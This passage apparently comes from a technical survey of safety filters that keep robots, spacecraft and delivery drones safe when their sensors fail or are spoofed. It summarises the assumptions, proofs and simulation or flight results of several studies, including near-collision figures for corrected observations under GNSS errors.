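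Sometimes no command satisfies every estimate. In a narrow space, for example, one estimate may require the robot to move forward and another to move back. The software then compares these two estimates with a third, from a filter that leaves out both suspect groups of sensors, and drops whichever of the two is too far from the third. With only two position sensors, none would be left to produce the third estimate.

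Zhang and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is now the accepted risk. The main assumptions are:

- The actual fault pattern is on the list.
- The remaining sensors still allow a stable estimate after the removal of any two listed groups.
- With probability at least 1 − ε, the filter that leaves out the faulty sensors stays within a known distance of the true state throughout the run.
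- A safe command exists whenever the estimates are close enough to one another.

The barrier function is a neural network, trained on sampled states to satisfy the safety conditions. The proof requires zero training loss as the spacing between samples approaches zero. In the tests, the software used 32,768 samples for a mobile robot with three state variables and 4,096 for a spacecraft with six. The proof therefore does not strictly cover the trained barriers, which could violate the safety conditions between samples.

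Both tests were simulations with two possible fault patterns. The mobile robot avoided a pedestrian despite a false satellite-navigation reading, and the spacecraft kept a safe distance from its target. A neural barrier trained without faults failed in both tests. The results show that the method can work, but the published trajectories are too few to estimate how often it fails.

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) needs less sensor redundancy than exact state recovery does. With up to s bad sensors, the plant must stay observable after any s sensors are removed, whereas recovering the exact state requires it to stay observable after any 2s are removed. The weaker condition is enough because the filter chooses a command that is safe for every state that may fit the readings. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) had already derived safety conditions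 under such attacks. *Secure Safety Filter* adds bounded measurement noise, which turns each possible state into a small region.

The filter was tested in simulation and on a real drone with two readings of each horizontal position and velocity. Under a sensor attack, the drone stayed inside its permitted area with the filter but left it without the filter. The proof assumes that a safe command always exists, which is hard to check in advance. When the software found none, it commanded the drone to stop. That is a sensible fallback for a hovering drone but dangerous for a machine that cannot stop safely.

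### Filtering a learned policy's actions or its readings

In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) tested both kinds of intervention on a learned policy that keeps delivery drones apart by changing their speed. They ran 100 simulated episodes for each setting, with about 65 drones per episode. Satellite navigation gave false positions and speeds, chosen to make other drones seem further away than they were.

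Both filters first calculated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the readings and an assumed error limit. One used this situation in a barrier condition to override unsafe actions. The other gave it to the policy as a corrected observation and let the policy choose the action. The table gives the results for corrected observations, with an assumed position error of up to 42 metres along each axis.

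| Largest actual position error per axis | Near collisions per episode, no filter | With corrected observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 15 m | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 30 m | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 60 m | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Correcting the observations reduced near collisions by 90 percent, averaged over the error levels tested. Overriding the policy's actions made almost no difference, although an action that met the barrier condition nearly always existed. Zongo and Wei explain that the barrier condition checks only one second ahead, whereas the policy has learned to resolve conflicts over many steps. Their action filter also predicts only its own drone's speed change, so its one-step check can be wrong when other drones change speed too.

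A barrier condition on actions can come with a formal proof that does not depend on the policy. Corrected observations cannot, because their safety depends on how well the policy responds to the dangerous situation they show. Correcting observations also raised near collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode when navigation was accurate. A fault detector could switch the correction on only when needed, but the drones would be unprotected until it detected the fault.
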